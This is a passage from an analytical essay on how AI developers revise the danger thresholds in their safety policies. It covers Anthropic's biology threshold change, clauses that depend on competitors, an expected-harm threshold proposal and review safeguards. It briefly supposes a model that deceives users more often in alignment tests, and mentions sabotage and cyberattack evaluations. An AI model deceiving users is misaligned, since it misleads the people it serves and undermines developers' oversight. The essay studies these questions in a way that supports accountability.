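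| How bad the weapon could be | Far worse than COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to cross |

The evidence on Mythos 5 was mixed. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In another trial, five teams planned a biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Experts also found that the model rarely produced new ideas and often continued with plans after identifying flaws in them.

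Mythos 5 fell just short of the new threshold but may have crossed the old one. Anthropic concluded that the model was near the border. Without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it couldn't replace most kinds of world-class expertise. Significant uplift is almost the same as the significant help in the old wording, so the model seems to have met that part of the old threshold. The old threshold also required that the weapons could be far worse than COVID-19, and Anthropic's published conclusion doesn't settle whether they could.

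Anthropic called the change a clarification because its past arguments that models fell short would still work under the new wording. But they would also still work if Anthropic had raised the threshold, since a model below the old threshold would also be below a higher one. A better defence is that Anthropic had already judged that Mythos Preview fell short on similar grounds, citing weak scientific reasoning and strategic judgement, so its evaluators may have been applying something like the new test all along.

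thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, considers the new threshold strictly harder to cross, and calls the change a weakening. He doubts that scarce specialists are the only barrier that matters, since a well-funded state might succeed with a group of second-tier virologists. "Strictly" overlooks the easier condition on how bad the weapon could be, but the harder condition was the one that decided the case of Mythos 5. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also says the revision raised the bar, and questions whether Anthropic should have relied on Mythos Preview's results instead of running new evaluations on Opus 4.8.

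Trials with human experts take weeks to arrange and grade, so Anthropic probably had some of Mythos 5's results by 26 May. If so, Anthropic knew that a model was close to the threshold when it made the change.

The change made little difference to users. Anthropic added filters for advanced biology to Fable 5, the public version of the model, and gave only vetted users access to those abilities, which is roughly what its policy called for above the threshold. But Anthropic didn't have to announce that a model had crossed the threshold, at a time when it believed a determined state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model without its safeguards.

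### Rules that depend on competitors

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because other developers' models are already dangerous, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and would cost Anthropic no more.

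Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. An internal advisory group reviews changes to the framework, and the company's leadership decides whether to adopt them.

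Google DeepMind plans to update its Frontier Safety Framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This provision is looser than OpenAI's clause, which lists conditions that outsiders can check.

All three companies are responding to a real problem, since the danger to the public may hardly fall if one careful developer stops and the rest carry on. But these clauses turn a limit based on harm into a comparison with other companies. If every developer only has to be a little safer than the least careful one, a single reckless release loosens the rules for all of them. OpenAI's check on overall risk may not prevent this, because another dangerous model adds little risk when several are already available.

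### If a developer holds a model back

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in October, but the model falls short of the company's standard in alignment tests because it deceives users more often than earlier models did. The developer shelves it and releases a better one in November.

This developer would have kept to its standard after seeing the results, despite an obvious commercial reason to accept them. A real case like this would count against the premise that a developer will always relax a threshold if it can. How strongly it counted would depend on details such as whether the developer had written down a pass mark beforehand, how far the model missed it, and how long the release was delayed. Giving up a month or so of sales is a much easier test than giving up a year's. The public is also more likely to hear about a cancelled release than about a quietly relaxed standard.

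### Deriving a common threshold from expected harm

If developers loosen their rules because of each other, one solution is a minimum threshold that applies to all of them. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose deriving it from expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

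They calculate this with and without AI, and add up the differences. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at some attack, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $200 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 4%, the harm rises to $600 million, so AI adds $400 million. Finally, they multiply the added harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. If limiting access to vetted users cut exposure to 5% of what it would be with a public release, the added harm would be $20 million.

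This would make it possible to compare policies written in different terms. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to additional harm, while OpenAI's thresholds refer to what a model can do. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

The numbers needed to set a threshold are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, within a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, but losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. They chose most of their other figures as illustrations. Under their central figures, to keep the additional harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of that from a public release. That limit rises to 7.5% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year and falls to 0.75%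 if it costs $1 trillion. The $1 billion benchmark comes from a California law and refers to a single incident, so it isn't really comparable with a yearly total.

For cyberattacks, they propose a series of minimum thresholds. A model reaches the lowest if it can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network using a fixed amount of computation. No model before 2026 completed it, but GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. Because a single success could be luck, a model counts as reaching the threshold only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate is above zero.

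That safeguard doesn't work, because with the method they specify, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once. The rule therefore amounts to "at least one success", and the outcome depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 5% success rate has a 40% chance of reaching the threshold in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. Fixing the number of attempts in advance, as they also propose, makes models comparable but doesn't rule out luck. Requiring the lower end to exceed some figure above zero would help, but somebody would have to justify that figure.

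The lowest threshold doesn't depend on the harm calculation either. Anterola and colleagues justify it by the change from no completed attacks to some, and say they would keep it even if the dollar figures changed. The threshold marks a break with past experience, which is a good reason to look closely at a model but doesn't show how much harm people can tolerate. Two models had already crossed it when the proposal appeared in July.

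They found too little evidence to propose a numerical threshold for biology. For automated research, they use the rate of progress instead of expected harm. No authority can yet enforce a common minimum. California's law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer can rewrite that framework. A shared threshold would at least stop one company from changing the threshold on its own, although a mistake in it would be harder to correct.

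### Safeguards for honest revision

The simplest safeguard is to make changes before seeing the results they affect. There is some evidence from medicine that this works. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 that 17 of 30 large American trials of heart disease treatments published before 2000 found a significant benefit. Only 2 of the 25 published later did, after researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

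Registration also works badly if nobody checks whether researchers followed their plans. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials published in five leading journals with the trials' original plans, and in 58 they found discrepancies that called for a correction letter. The journals published only 23 of the letters.

An AI developer could adopt a similar rule, under which a tighter threshold can apply immediately but a looser one applies only to models whose testing begins after it is published. Anthropic would then have had to judge Mythos 5 by the old wording if the model's tests began before 26 May. If the old wording was defective, the company could have said so and published the verdicts under both wordings.

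Anthropic's rules already require separate approval, but there is little evidence of how much it achieves. The board approved the rewrite and every revision since. It may have improved or blocked other proposals in private, and any such cases would be worth publishing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers, but the board only has to consult the trust on changes to the policy itself.

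Published reasons and redlines, which are copies with the changes marked, help people find changes. After version 3.0 appeared, readers pointed out unclear passages, and Anthropic rewrote them within six weeks. But even an attentive reader like thezvi didn't notice the May revision until he read about it in the Opus 4.8 system card. He then objected publicly, and the wording stayed. Publication makes a loosened threshold visible and perhaps embarrassing, but none of these cases shows that it stopped anyone from loosening one.

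When a developer rewords a threshold, rescoring earlier models would make the effect of the change much clearer. The developer could publish a short table showing which recent models cross the old version, the new one, both or neither. This needs no new tests when the evidence already exists. Thezvi made a similar request, asking Anthropic to say so if a model crossed only the old version. Anthropic came closest to doing this when it wrote that several past models would meet its new threshold for sabotage, but it didn't name them. There are too few examples to tell whether the practice would change developers' decisions.

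Outside review has the best record so far. METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research and found the evidence inadequate, and Anthropic planned changes to its report. But METR was reviewing how the company had applied a threshold, not whether it should have changed one. Anthropic also commissions a yearly review of whether it has followed its own procedures, but a badly chosen threshold would pass that review if the board had properly approved it. Williams and Freund argue that the company still largely evaluates itself.

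Outsiders can also review a decision without an invitation. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* assesses Anthropic's later judgement on novel weapons from the public evidence, and notes that this judgement depends on evaluations that need many human participants. Few outsiders could afford to repeat those evaluations, but they could compare the old and new wordings of a threshold against the developer's published results if the developer gave them a few weeks' notice before the new wording took effect. Anthropic's current rules allow it to publish a change on the day the change takes effect.
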